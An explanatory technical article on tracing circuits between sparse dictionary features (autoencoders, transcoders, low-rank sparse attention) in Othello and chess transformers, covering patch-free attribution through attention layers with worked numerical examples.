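# Tracing circuits between sparse dictionary features in Othello and chess transformers

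## Othello, chess and the transformers that play them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, based on analysing the numbers inside the network and not only its behaviour. Much of this research looks for circuits, which are small sets of internal units, with the connections between them, that carry out an identifiable part of the computation. Researchers most want to understand language models, but nobody can write down in advance what the right internal computation of a language model would be, so it is hard to tell whether an appealing account of a circuit is correct.

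Claims about circuits are easier to check in board games than in language, because a short program can list where the pieces stand and which moves are legal. Researchers can compare a proposed circuit for a legal move with that list. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traces circuits in an Othello model. It treats the game as practice for studying language models, because Othello is too complex for a model to rely on memory alone but small enough to keep the explanations manageable.

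### The rules of Othello, and what a move list leaves out

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each tries to have the most discs at the end. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken run of opposing discs along a row, column or diagonal. The enclosed discs then change colour. The game ends when neither player has a legal move.

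Here is the middle of the board before and after Black opens at C5, with letters for rows and numbers for columns:

```
 Before            After Black plays C5

    3 4 5 6            3 4 5 6
 C  . . . .         C  . . B .
 D  . B W .         D  . B B .
 E  . W B .         E  . W B .
 F  . . . .         F  . . . .
```

The new disc on C5 and the black disc on E5 enclose the white disc on D5, which turns black. White now has three legal replies: C4, C6 and E6. If White picks C6, the discs on C6 and E4 enclose D5 along a diagonal, and D5 turns white again.

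In Othello, a move is legal if its square starts at least one line pattern, which is an empty square followed in one direction by one or more opposing discs and then by one of the player's own. Legality is therefore an OR over line patterns, each of which is an AND over several squares.

Suppose that a network receives only the list "C5, C6" and has to predict the next move. D5 has changed colour twice, but the list doesn't mention it. As long as the players alternate, the network can tell whose turn it is from the length of the list. The empty squares are also easy to find, since a square outside the centre is empty until it appears in the list. The colours are the hard part, because each depends on every earlier flip in order. The network needs them to find Black's legal moves, which in this position are C7, D6, E3 and F4. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks the state of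 an Othello board is much harder to calculate than that of a chess board, because one move can flip discs right across the board (Nanda, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*).

### The models

All the networks here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of items called tokens and keeps a separate running computation for each.

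Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the original Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations*. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. At each point in a game, the network uses only the moves so far to give each of the 60 squares a score, or logit, as the next move. The training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received neither the board nor the rules, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that its training objective has nothing to do with winning. If the next move is chosen uniformly at random from the legal moves, the best possible prediction divides the probability equally among them.

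On games outside the training set, this network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check whether memorization could explain the result, Li and colleagues trained the network again without any games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. These figures cover only the top-ranked move, so a network could score perfectly while missing some of the other legal moves. A low error rate therefore does not by itself show that the network applies the rule in full.

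He and colleagues retrained a smaller version, with about 1.2 million parameters, for their circuit work. They left out dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, because it encourages the network to store the same information in several places, which makes circuits harder to trace. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99.5%. The Othello results don't seem specific to one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on the game and found highly similar board features in them.

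There are two different kinds of chess network. One is a language model that Adam Karvonen trained on the written record of 16 million human games from Lichess, in the usual notation ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3"). Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied it alongside Othello-GPT in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* and report that it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Like Othello-GPT, it has to reconstruct the board from the history of moves. But its training games come from people who were trying to win, so it learns their habits along with the rules.

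BT4, a network from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero (LC0), takes the board as input, with one token for each of the 64 squares. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), each token encodes the piece on its square in the current position and the seven before it, plus castling rights and similar details, and the board is shown from the perspective of the side to move. BT4's input therefore already distinguishes own pieces from opposing ones, which an Othello network must work out from the move list.

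LC0 networks learn through repeated self-play. As Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, the current network guides a tree search over possible continuations, the search plays games against itself, and the network then trains to predict the moves that the search preferred and the result of the game. BT4, an LC0 network, plays well even without search. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that, with the search off, it solved 99.6% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move and 70.7% of those with a checkmate in five.

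| Model | One token stands for | Layers | Width | Trained to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT (Li and colleagues) | a move | 8 | 512 | the next move of a random legal game |
| Small Othello-GPT (He and colleagues) | a move | 6 | 128 | the next move of a random legal game |
| Chess language model (Karvonen and colleagues) | a piece of the game's text | 8 | 512 | the next piece of text in a human game |
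| LC0 BT4 (Lin and colleagues) | a square | 15 | 1,024 | the moves a search preferred, and the result |

The last column affects how a researcher can check a circuit. In Othello-GPT the behaviour to explain is legality, which the rules define completely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes LC0's policy network, the part that picks moves, as outputting a probability distribution over legal moves only, so a researcher has to explain the network's preference among them, which no rule determines. Monroe and colleagues note that some positions have several best moves, one reason even a perfect network could not always match the move in the training data. The rules of chess still determine many smaller facts, such as whether a bishop reaches a given square or whether a move gives mate. A researcher can check parts of a chess circuit against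 those facts, but has no formula for the final choice of move.

### Inside a transformer

At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the input, and every layer adds something to it. Layers come in two kinds, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron), which alternate. Ignoring some rescaling, the final vector at a position is a plain sum:

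$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{input}} + \sum_{l}\left(a_l + m_l\right)$$

where $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the $l$-th attention and MLP layers. A last linear map turns the final vector into logits in Othello-GPT. Because the stream is a sum, one can ask how much each term contributed to a given logit.

The small Othello model applies the rescaling, called LayerNorm, to the copy of the stream that each layer reads, which leaves the sum intact. BT4 rescales the stream itself after each addition, so the sum holds only if we treat the scaling factors as fixed.

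Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head does two separable things. Its QK circuit (for query and key) decides how strongly a destination token $i$ attends to a source token $j$. Up to a constant, the score is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^{\top} (W_K x_j)$$

and a softmax turns the scores for each destination into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. Its OV circuit (for output and value) decides what the head copies across, so that position $i$ receives $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. With the weights held fixed, this second step is linear in the source vectors. In Othello-GPT attention carries information from earlier moves to later ones, and in BT4 from square to square. BT4 also adds to each score a positional term that a module called smolgen computes from the whole board.

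An MLP layer works on one sequence position at a time. It maps the vector at that position into a hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and maps the result back. The hidden coordinates are the neurons. The nonlinearity lets the network form conditions such as "D5 is white and E5 is black", but it also makes MLP layers harder to trace than attention.

### Features, probes and dictionaries

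The architecture supplies neurons as candidate units for a circuit. The usual objection to using them is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than its vectors have dimensions. It can do so by giving each property its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In the small Othello model, the board alone could take up every dimension. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, so describing the board can take two independent directions per square, or 128 in total. The model's width is also 128, and it has to represent recent flips and legal moves as well.

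Researchers can find a meaningful direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations. If the probe is linear, training gives a probe direction. Li and colleagues first used probes to recover the Othello board from the network's activations, and Nanda found that linear probes are enough if the target is "mine, theirs or empty" instead of "black, white or empty". A probe can find only properties the researcher chose to look for, and it may pick up information that the network never uses.

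A sparse dictionary does without labels. The standard kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Karvonen and colleagues define as a network that rebuilds an activation vector $x$ from a few of its features:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Each dictionary feature has an encoder vector, which the autoencoder compares with $x$ to compute the strength $f_i(x)$, and a decoder vector $d_i$, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so most strengths are zero on any one input. There are usually many more features than dimensions. He and colleagues, for example, trained 1,024 features for each 128-dimensional layer output. Someone then has to work out what each feature means by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

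An autoencoder describes the vector at one place in the network, while transcoders and low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) imitate a layer's computation. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. Lorsa does the same for an attention layer, using many heads that each move a single number along one output direction. Lin and colleagues fitted both to every layer of BT4, with 16,384 features in each module and 30 active on each square.

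### The motive for tracing without patching

Once features have been identified, a circuit is a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges record how much one feature contributes to another or to a move. The task is to find the edges. The established method is activation patching, in which researchers replace or remove one internal activation, run the model again, and see what changes. Its great attraction is that it is a real experiment on the model. He et al. wanted an alternative for several reasons.

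Patching can put the network into a state that no real game produces. If patching removes a feature for "D5 is white" but leaves everything that normally accompanies it, later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training, and their response may be poor evidence of how the network behaves in ordinary play.

When one component of a network is removed, later components sometimes change their output and partly restore the result, which researchers call self-repair or the hydra effect. Patching then makes an important feature look unimportant. Nanda found suggestive evidence of this in the original Othello-GPT, where the last MLP layer lowered a certain logit, but lowered it less when he patched something earlier in the network. He suspects that dropout caused this redundancy.

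Full patching also takes a lot of computation, because finding what feeds a single feature requires rerunning the model for every candidate upstream feature. He and colleagues count about 1,000 active features in each residual stream of their small Othello model. BT4 has 57,600 for a single position, with 30 active features per square in each of two modules, across 15 layers and 64 squares. Direct patching needs less computation because it reruns only the module that computes the target feature. According to He and colleagues' comparison, its computation grows at the same rate as their method's, so the only remaining objection to direct patching is the concern about unnatural activations.

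Patch-free attribution calculates each feature's contribution from a single recorded run. The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, and each output is approximately a sum of dictionary features, so wherever the next step is linear, multiplying a feature by known weights gives its share of the result. The method doesn't intervene on the network, so it avoids unnatural states and doesn't trigger self-repair. For the same reason, even a large computed contribution is only a hypothesis about the model that still needs to be tested.

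In these games, the rules can be used for part of that checking. A proposed circuit for the move C7 should include the white disc on C6 and the black disc on C5. If it doesn't, either the circuit is incomplete or the network may be using a shortcut. Whether a person can recognize those discs in the circuit depends on what its nodes are, so the question is which units (neurons, probe directions or dictionary features) produce a circuit that a person can both read and check.

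## Choosing which activations to decompose

Each dictionary describes a transformer's activations at one place in the network, so tracing a circuit requires relating features from different places. For example, to measure how much an early feature for "D5 is theirs" contributes to a late feature for "C5 is legal", a researcher has to follow the early feature's decoder vector to the point where the network computes the late feature and account for everything else that arrives there. The difficulty depends on which activations the dictionaries describe.

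### Five candidate sites

He et al. compare five places to train a dictionary: the token embeddings, an MLP's hidden layer, an MLP's output, an attention layer's output, and the residual stream between layers.

A token's embedding is the vector the network looks up for it before any layer runs. Embeddings are a reasonable place to start, but they can't explain much by themselves. In Othello-GPT, the embedding of the move C5 is the same in every game, so a dictionary of embeddings can't contain a feature for which player owns a square.

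One option is the residual stream, which holds everything the earlier layers have computed. Karvonen and colleagues trained their dictionaries there, after the sixth layer of both the Othello network and the chess language model, because linear probes could read many board properties accurately at that depth. This suits their aim of finding out what the network represents at one point.

A circuit needs at least two points, and He and colleagues see a problem with both ways of getting them. A single dictionary for all depths has to cope with vectors whose statistics change from layer to layer, which distorts the features. Separate dictionaries avoid this, but then the change that a layer makes to the stream is, leaving out biases and errors,

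$$x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}} \approx \sum_i f'_i\, d'_i - \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

where the primes mark the later dictionary. The left-hand side is what the layer added, which is exactly what a circuit has to explain. The right-hand side consists of two lists of features in two different sets of directions, and in general nothing cancels. If the stream already carried the owner of D5 before this layer, both dictionaries may well have a feature for it, but the two features will probably point in slightly different directions, and the later dictionary may have merged D5 with a neighbouring square. Someone would have to match up the concepts in the two dictionaries before working out what the layer had done.

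The hidden layer of an MLP has different drawbacks. In the small Othello model it has 512 neurons, compared with 128 dimensions in the residual stream. He et al. estimate that a dictionary for the hidden layer needs 4 to 16 times as many parameters as one for the MLP's output. Some of the dictionary's features may also have no effect on the rest of the network. The MLP's last step is a linear map from 512 dimensions to 128, which sends at least 384 dimensions of the hidden layer to zero, and the dictionary can learn features for variation in those dimensions.

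He et al. therefore recommend decomposing everything that the network writes to the stream, namely the embeddings and the output of every attention and MLP layer. The same group set out the resulting sum in full for the language model GPT-2, in a paper by Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. At each token position, the stream that a later layer receives is

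$$x = p + \sum_{S}\Big(\sum_i f_i^S\, d_i^S + \varepsilon^S\Big)$$

Here $S$ runs over all upstream dictionaries, $p$ encodes the token's position, and $\varepsilon^S$ is the part of an output that dictionary $S$ does not reconstruct. In the small Othello model, the input to the last MLP is a sum over eleven dictionaries of layer outputs, plus the embedding. Each feature enters the sum once, at the layer that wrote it, and later layers do not change its strength or direction. If a later unit takes the dot product of the residual stream with a vector $e$, feature $i$ contributes exactly $f_i\,(e \cdot d_i)$ to the result.

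The sum holds only up to the input of the later layer, so finding what activates a feature in that layer's output still requires tracing back through the layer itself. The scheme also produces some duplicate features, because several layers may write the same fact to the residual stream, and each layer's dictionary will then have its own feature for it. He et al. found many features with the same or nearly the same meaning, although they had trained the network without dropout.

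### How He and colleagues trained their dictionaries

The test case was the small six-layer Othello-GPT, which He et al. trained on about a billion sequences. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder, with 1,024 units, on the output of each attention and MLP layer. In the standard form that Ge and colleagues give, an autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f$$

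and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The rows of $W_E$ are the encoder vectors and the columns of $W_D$ are the decoder vectors. The last term, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and usually makes the reconstruction worse.

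He et al. think they set the penalty too low. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but about 75% of the units in each dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active on 50,000 inputs. The remaining features were active very often. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes by its interpretability team, an average of about 60 to 100 features were active per input, depending on the dictionary. In some late MLP layers the average was close to 128, the width of the model. He et al. contrast this with an earlier language-model dictionary that typically had 10 to 20 active features for a 512-dimensional layer.

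These figures make the near-perfect reconstruction less impressive. With 75% of the units dead, each dictionary has about 256 live ones. Any 128 perpendicular directions, meaningful or not, can be combined with their opposites to form a 256-unit dictionary that reconstructs every vector exactly with at most 128 units active. The Othello dictionaries used somewhat fewer active units than this in most layers, so the sparsity penalty had some effect, but showing that their features are meaningful requires examining the features themselves.

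He and colleagues attribute most of the density to the game. Every square on the board has a definite state, so the model has a lot to represent at once, especially in the middle layers. Features also become active more often as a game goes on and the position gets more complicated. They also suspect that their training was not optimal. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't tell how much each contributes because they don't report a second set of dictionaries trained with a stronger sparsity penalty.

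Each feature was labelled by collecting the 2,048 board states, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most strongly and plotting statistics such as the last move, the owner of each square, the legal moves and the discs that had just flipped. For one unit in the first attention layer, the last move was on the same square in all 2,048 states, so it was labelled as a feature for that move.

A label of this kind is based on the top 0.17% of inputs. Anthropic's team note that, in their experience, features in dictionaries as dense as these tend to respond to several unrelated things when they are weakly active. They would like to see tests of how specifically each feature tracks its supposed meaning, and they suggest that sparser dictionaries might give crisper circuits. Weak activations matter for tracing in particular because a traced sum includes every active feature, and the labels are least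 reliable for the many features that are only weakly active.

### What the features represent at each depth

He et al. number the layers from 0 to 5 and write L1A for the attention output of layer 1 and L1M for its MLP output. The kinds of feature change with depth:

| What the feature marks | Where it mainly appears | Examples (squares as the paper labels them) |
|---|---|---|
| The current move | L0A and L0M, with some up to L3M | move at g-3; move at a-4 that flips the disc above |
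| The state of a square | L1A to L4M | f-1 is the opponent's; e-2 is own |
| An empty square | L5A | c-3 is empty |
| A legal move | L5M | b-3 is legal |

The order is roughly what one would expect from the rules. The network has to compute what was played and what flipped before it can determine who owns each square, and it needs the owners to determine which moves are legal. The L5M features also add directly to the logits of the corresponding moves, so they are natural starting points for tracing backwards.

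The late appearance of features for empty squares is more surprising, because emptiness is the easiest part of the board to work out from a move list. The network may not need to represent it earlier, since an attention layer at any depth can check whether a square has appeared in the list, and the result is needed only at the end, to determine which moves are legal.

### Finding every type and finding every instance

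He and colleagues report that dictionary learning found every type of feature that earlier researchers had found with probes. This is a good result for a method that uses no labels, but a single example is enough to count a type, such as "a given square is empty", as found. The claim would still be true if the dictionaries had features for only half of the empty squares.

Own and opposing discs on 64 squares make 128 possible features, empty squares could add as many as 64 more, and a move can be legal on 60 squares. He et al. give several examples of each type but don't say how many they recovered. With a reconstruction this good, the dictionary must still contain information about any square without its own feature, probably spread across features with other labels. A circuit that depends on such a square would then pass through a group of features that nobody would recognise as representing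 it.

Testing for instances requires a list of properties fixed in advance. Karvonen and colleagues introduced such a test, which they call coverage. For each property on the list, such as "there is a black disc on D5", they find the single feature that predicts it best and score the prediction, then average the scores. The list has 128 entries for Othello discs and 768 for chess pieces. A dictionary with excellent features for some squares and none for the rest scores poorly, although it would pass a test based on types.

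### Later designs: replacing the computation

Later researchers kept the idea of decomposing whatever the layers write, and changed what the dictionary reads. For attention, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the autoencoder back by one step. Each head produces a short vector $z_k$, and a matrix $W_O$ maps all of these together into the layer's output. They joined the head vectors end to end into one long vector and decomposed that:

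$$z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_i f_i(z_{\text{cat}})\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(z_{\text{cat}})$$

Since $W_O$ is linear, they expected to find the same features as in the layer's output. The advantage is that each decoder vector $d_i$ now splits into one slice per head, $d_{i,1}, d_{i,2}, \dots$, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. Head $k$'s share is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2}$$

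The problem of wasted dimensions in the MLP's hidden layer mostly disappears here, because the joined vector has the same width as the stream and $W_O$ doesn't have to discard anything. In the smallest GPT-2 model, these dictionaries averaged between 3 and 21 active features, depending on the layer. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the real vector with its reconstruction, this preserved 76% to 99% of the predictive performance that the model loses when the vector is set to zero. These dictionaries are far sparser than the Othello ones but leave a larger error.

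An autoencoder of either kind replaces an activation with a sum of features and leaves the layer's own computation as it was. For an MLP this means that the neurons still sit between the upstream features and the features of the output, and a single output feature usually depends on a great many neurons. The strength of the link between two features then changes with the input, because different neurons are active on different boards. A transcoder avoids the neurons. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it, it computes

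$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

A transcoder differs from an autoencoder only in its target, which is the MLP's output instead of the MLP's input. A transcoder feature therefore reads directly from the residual stream, and an upstream feature $i$ contributes $f_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$ to the input of transcoder feature $j$, where $e_j$ is $j$'s encoder vector and $d_i$ is $i$'s decoder vector. The strength $f_i$ varies from board to board, but the dot product is fixed after training.

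A transcoder is itself an MLP with a nonlinear function in the middle, but Ge and colleagues argue that sparsity is what matters. The transcoder's nonlinearity acts on a few features that a person can hope to read, and only decides whether each one is active, whereas the original MLP's nonlinearity acts on neurons that have no clear meaning. Transcoder features seem to be about as readable as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind from one layer of a language model, without knowing which were which, and found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable, which is a negligible difference for samples this small.

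The drawback is that a transcoder is a different network from the original MLP, so it may compute nearly the right output in a different way. The size of the error wouldn't reveal this.

Low-rank sparse attention applies the same idea to attention layers. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, designed it for cases where several heads share one function, or one head has several. Each Lorsa head $h$ computes attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ like an ordinary head, but moves only a single number:

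$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\,(w_V^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{Top-}K} z_i^h\, w_O^h$$

Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z_i^h$ contribute to the output at each position, so training needs no L1 penalty and minimises only the squared difference from the real attention output. The direction $w_O^h$ acts as a decoder vector, and the terms of the first sum show which earlier tokens supplied the activation. In a small language model, about 6,000 of these heads replaced the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active per token.

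The simplification applies only to the OV circuit. When He, Wang and colleagues tried to shrink the QK circuit too, performance dropped markedly, so they kept it at full size and let groups of Lorsa heads share it. They acknowledge that this makes it less certain that each head can be understood separately.

The transcoders that Lin and colleagues fitted to the chess network BT4 also select features by Top-$K$ instead of a penalty, with $f = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E)$.

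| Design | Input | Target | What it replaces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a layer's output | the output | the same vector | an activation | the part of the output that no feature rebuilds |
| SAE on joined head outputs | the head vectors before $W_O$ | the same vector | an activation | the missing part, which reaches the stream through $W_O$ |
| Transcoder | the MLP's input | the MLP's output | a computation | real MLP output minus predicted output |
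| Lorsa | the attention layer's input at all positions | the attention output | a computation | real attention output minus predicted output |

Whatever the design, the reconstruction error enters the residual stream along with the features, and later layers take both as input. Ge and colleagues call the error an uninterpretable leaf node in the circuit graph: it has downstream effects but no traceable inputs. They remove these nodes before looking for circuits, even though the errors tend to help the model's performance. A small error therefore matters a lot to anyone who wants a complete circuit, and in this respect the dense Othello dictionaries have an advantage over sparser ones.

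Switching from autoencoders to Lorsa may not reduce the errors much. He, Wang and colleagues trained both on the same attention layers and found that their errors were correlated in size and pointed in similar directions, so both methods seem to miss some of the same structure. Most units were inactive in both cases, even after a search for better training settings, whereas well-configured dictionaries of the same size for MLP outputs have few dead units. The weak L1 penalty may therefore not fully explain the dead units in the Othello attention dictionaries. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes the problem to attention outputs being concentrated in only part of the space available to them. For Lorsa, it proposes initializing each new head inside the subspace that one of the original heads uses, then setting the new head's output direction by passing that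 initialization through the original head's OV circuit.

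## Tracing features through attention

In an Othello model, information passes from one move to another only through attention layers. If a feature for "c-2 is theirs" is active in an attention layer's output on move 8, the layer's heads must have assembled it from the residual streams at moves 1 to 8. Tracing the feature means working out how much each upstream feature at each of those moves contributed through each head. He and colleagues first treat each head's attention pattern as given and trace only what the head copies, which depends on the OV circuit. They then use the QK circuit to examine why the head attended where it did.

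### What a head copies

Before an attention layer does anything else, LayerNorm rescales its copy of the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are both linear, so we can write them together as one matrix $G$. Only the division by $\sigma(x)$ is nonlinear. He and colleagues record the value of $\sigma$ at each token and treat it as a constant, which gives

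$$\mathrm{LN}(x_j) = \frac{G x_j}{\sigma_j} + \beta$$

Other circuit work often uses the same trick. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, also recomputes the mean but keeps the denominator at its recorded value, and notes that this does not change the model's output on that input.

Freezing $\sigma$ affects what a contribution means. If we doubled every coordinate of $x$, real LayerNorm would return the same vector, because $\sigma$ would double too, but the frozen version would double $G x_j/\sigma_j$. A traced contribution is therefore a share of the value the model computed, not a prediction of what the model would do without the feature.

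The attention weights also come from the recorded run. Once $A^h_{ij}$, the weight that head $h$ gives to source token $j$ from destination token $i$, is a constant, the head's output is a linear function of the source streams:

$$o^h_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V \left(\frac{G x_j}{\sigma_j} + \beta\right)$$

Each $x_j$ is a sum of upstream features with strengths $f_{k,j}$ and decoder vectors $d_k$, plus the embeddings and reconstruction errors. The downstream feature $Y$ belongs to the dictionary for this layer's output, so its encoder vector $e_Y$ takes a dot product with the sum of all the heads' outputs. Putting these together, the contribution of feature $k$ at token $j$ to feature $Y$ at token $i$, through head $h$, is

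$$C^h = A^h_{ij} \cdot \frac{f_{k,j}}{\sigma_j} \cdot \left(e_Y^{\top} W^h_O W^h_V G\, d_k\right)$$

The product in brackets is a single number that depends only on the weights and the two dictionaries, while the other factors depend on the game. Summing $C^h$ over the heads gives the whole edge between the two features. Summing over all features and source tokens too, then adding the terms for embeddings, errors and biases, gives exactly the input to $Y$'s ReLU.

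Here is one edge with invented numbers. Suppose that "c-2 is mine" is active on move 7 with strength 3, that $\sigma$ there is 1.5, and that $G d_k$ is $(1, 0)$ in a stream with just two dimensions. The downstream feature is "c-2 is theirs" on move 8, with encoder vector $(0.5, -1)$. Two heads carry the edge:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight from move 8 to move 7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
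| $W_O W_V$ applied to $(1, 0)$ | $(0, -2)$ | $(-0.8, 0)$ |
| Dot product with $(0.5, -1)$ | 2 | −0.4 |
| Contribution, with $3/1.5 = 2$ | 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2.0 | 0.25 × 2 × (−0.4) = −0.2 |

The edge contributes 1.8 in total to the value entering the downstream feature's ReLU. If that value were 6, the edge would account for 30% of it.

Because the formula is linear, He and colleagues expect it to give the same result as direct patching. This should be true as long as the patching also holds the attention weights and $\sigma$ fixed. An upstream feature can also change where the head attends, which the formula leaves out.

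### A board-state feature on move 8

He and colleagues tried this on a randomly chosen game, tracing the most active feature in the attention output of layer 2, L2A474. White has just played b-4 on move 8. The new disc and the white disc on d-2 enclose c-3, which turns white. The relevant part of the board now looks like this, with dots for squares that don't matter here:

```
     2  3  4
 b   .  .  W
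 c   B  W  .
 d   W  B  W
 e   .  .  B
```

L2A474 represents the owners of the six marked squares in rows c to e. Its three largest contributors are all features from layer 1's MLP, but each comes from a different move:

| Source | Feature | What it marks at that move | On move 8 | Main head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 6 (White) | L1M179 | d-2 is mine | still mine | 5 |
| Move 7 (Black) | L1M755 | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are mine | theirs | 2 |
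| Move 8 (White) | L1M379 | c-3 and d-4 are mine | still mine | 5 |

The change of head makes sense because the model stores "mine" and "theirs" relative to whoever made the move at that token, so what was "mine" on Black's move has to become "theirs" on White's. A head applies the same matrix $W_O W_V$ to every source token, and its attention weights are never negative. It therefore can't preserve ownership when it copies from White's moves and reverse it when it copies from Black's, so the model needs a different head for each. He and colleagues speculate, based on the attention patterns, that head 5 attends to the player's own moves and head 2 to the opponent's.

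They also report the share of each edge that came from its main head: 110%, 105% and 113%. A share can exceed 100% when other heads' contributions have the opposite sign. In the invented example above, head A contributes 2.0 to an edge worth 1.8, so its share is 111% and head B's is −11%. In the real model, the other heads' shares totaled between −5% and −13% per edge, and the paper describes these heads as having almost no effect. He and colleagues mention a head 7 elsewhere in the model, so if every layer has the same number of heads, at least seven others shared that total, averaging less than 2% each.

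The circuit matches the board, including the disc that has just changed colour. The MLP layers compute the flip of c-3, and L1M379 already marks the result at move 8 by the time layer 2's attention runs.

The evidence for the circuit is still thin. It rests on one input, and He and colleagues say they don't claim a universal understanding of the model. More seriously, the top three contributors explain only a small proportion of L2A474's activation. They attribute this to redundancy, saying that most of the remaining contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning as the top three. This is plausible, since their dictionaries contain many such duplicates. Grouping all the contributors by meaning and adding up each group would be an easy check, but they don't give those totals. Without them, we don't know how much of the rest of the circuit would be as readable as these three edges.

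A fuller accounting might reveal outdated information. Black owned c-3 on move 7, so a head that copies from that move could bring in the old owner along with facts that are still true. He and colleagues suspect that OV circuits do this routinely and that features for recent flips usually cancel the error. They suggest that when the cancellation fails, the model may get the board wrong and make a bad move prediction.

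### Why a head attends where it does

The OV formula takes the attention weight as given. To explain the weight, we have to go back to the score that a head computes for each pair of tokens before softmax:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\,\big(W_Q\, \mathrm{LN}(x_i)\big)^{\top}\big(W_K\, \mathrm{LN}(x_j)\big)$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of the head's query and key vectors. With $\sigma$ frozen again, both sides are sums of features. Multiplying them out gives one term for every pair made of a feature $k$ at the destination and a feature $l$ at the source:

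$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sum_l \frac{f_{k,i}\, f_{l,j}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\; (G d_k)^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, (G d_l) \;+\; \text{other terms}$$

The other terms pair features with biases, embeddings and reconstruction errors, or pair these with each other. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the same expansion for language models, with the bias terms in full.

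Pairs are necessary because a single feature often has no fixed effect on the score. Suppose we want a head to attend to the opponent's moves. We could code Black's moves as $c = 1$ and White's as $c = -1$, and let the score between destination $i$ and source $j$ be $-4\,c_i c_j$. Moves by different players then score 4, and moves by the same player score −4. The source feature "this was a white move" therefore raises the score if Black moved at the destination and lowers it if White did.

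*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. In the small Othello model, the input to layer 1 contains features from two dictionaries. If each has 60 to 100 active features, a single attention score has between 14,400 and 40,000 pairs. In the later layers, the stream has about 1,000 active features, which gives around a million pairs. A researcher can rank the pairs and read the top few, but the many small terms may add up to more than those few.

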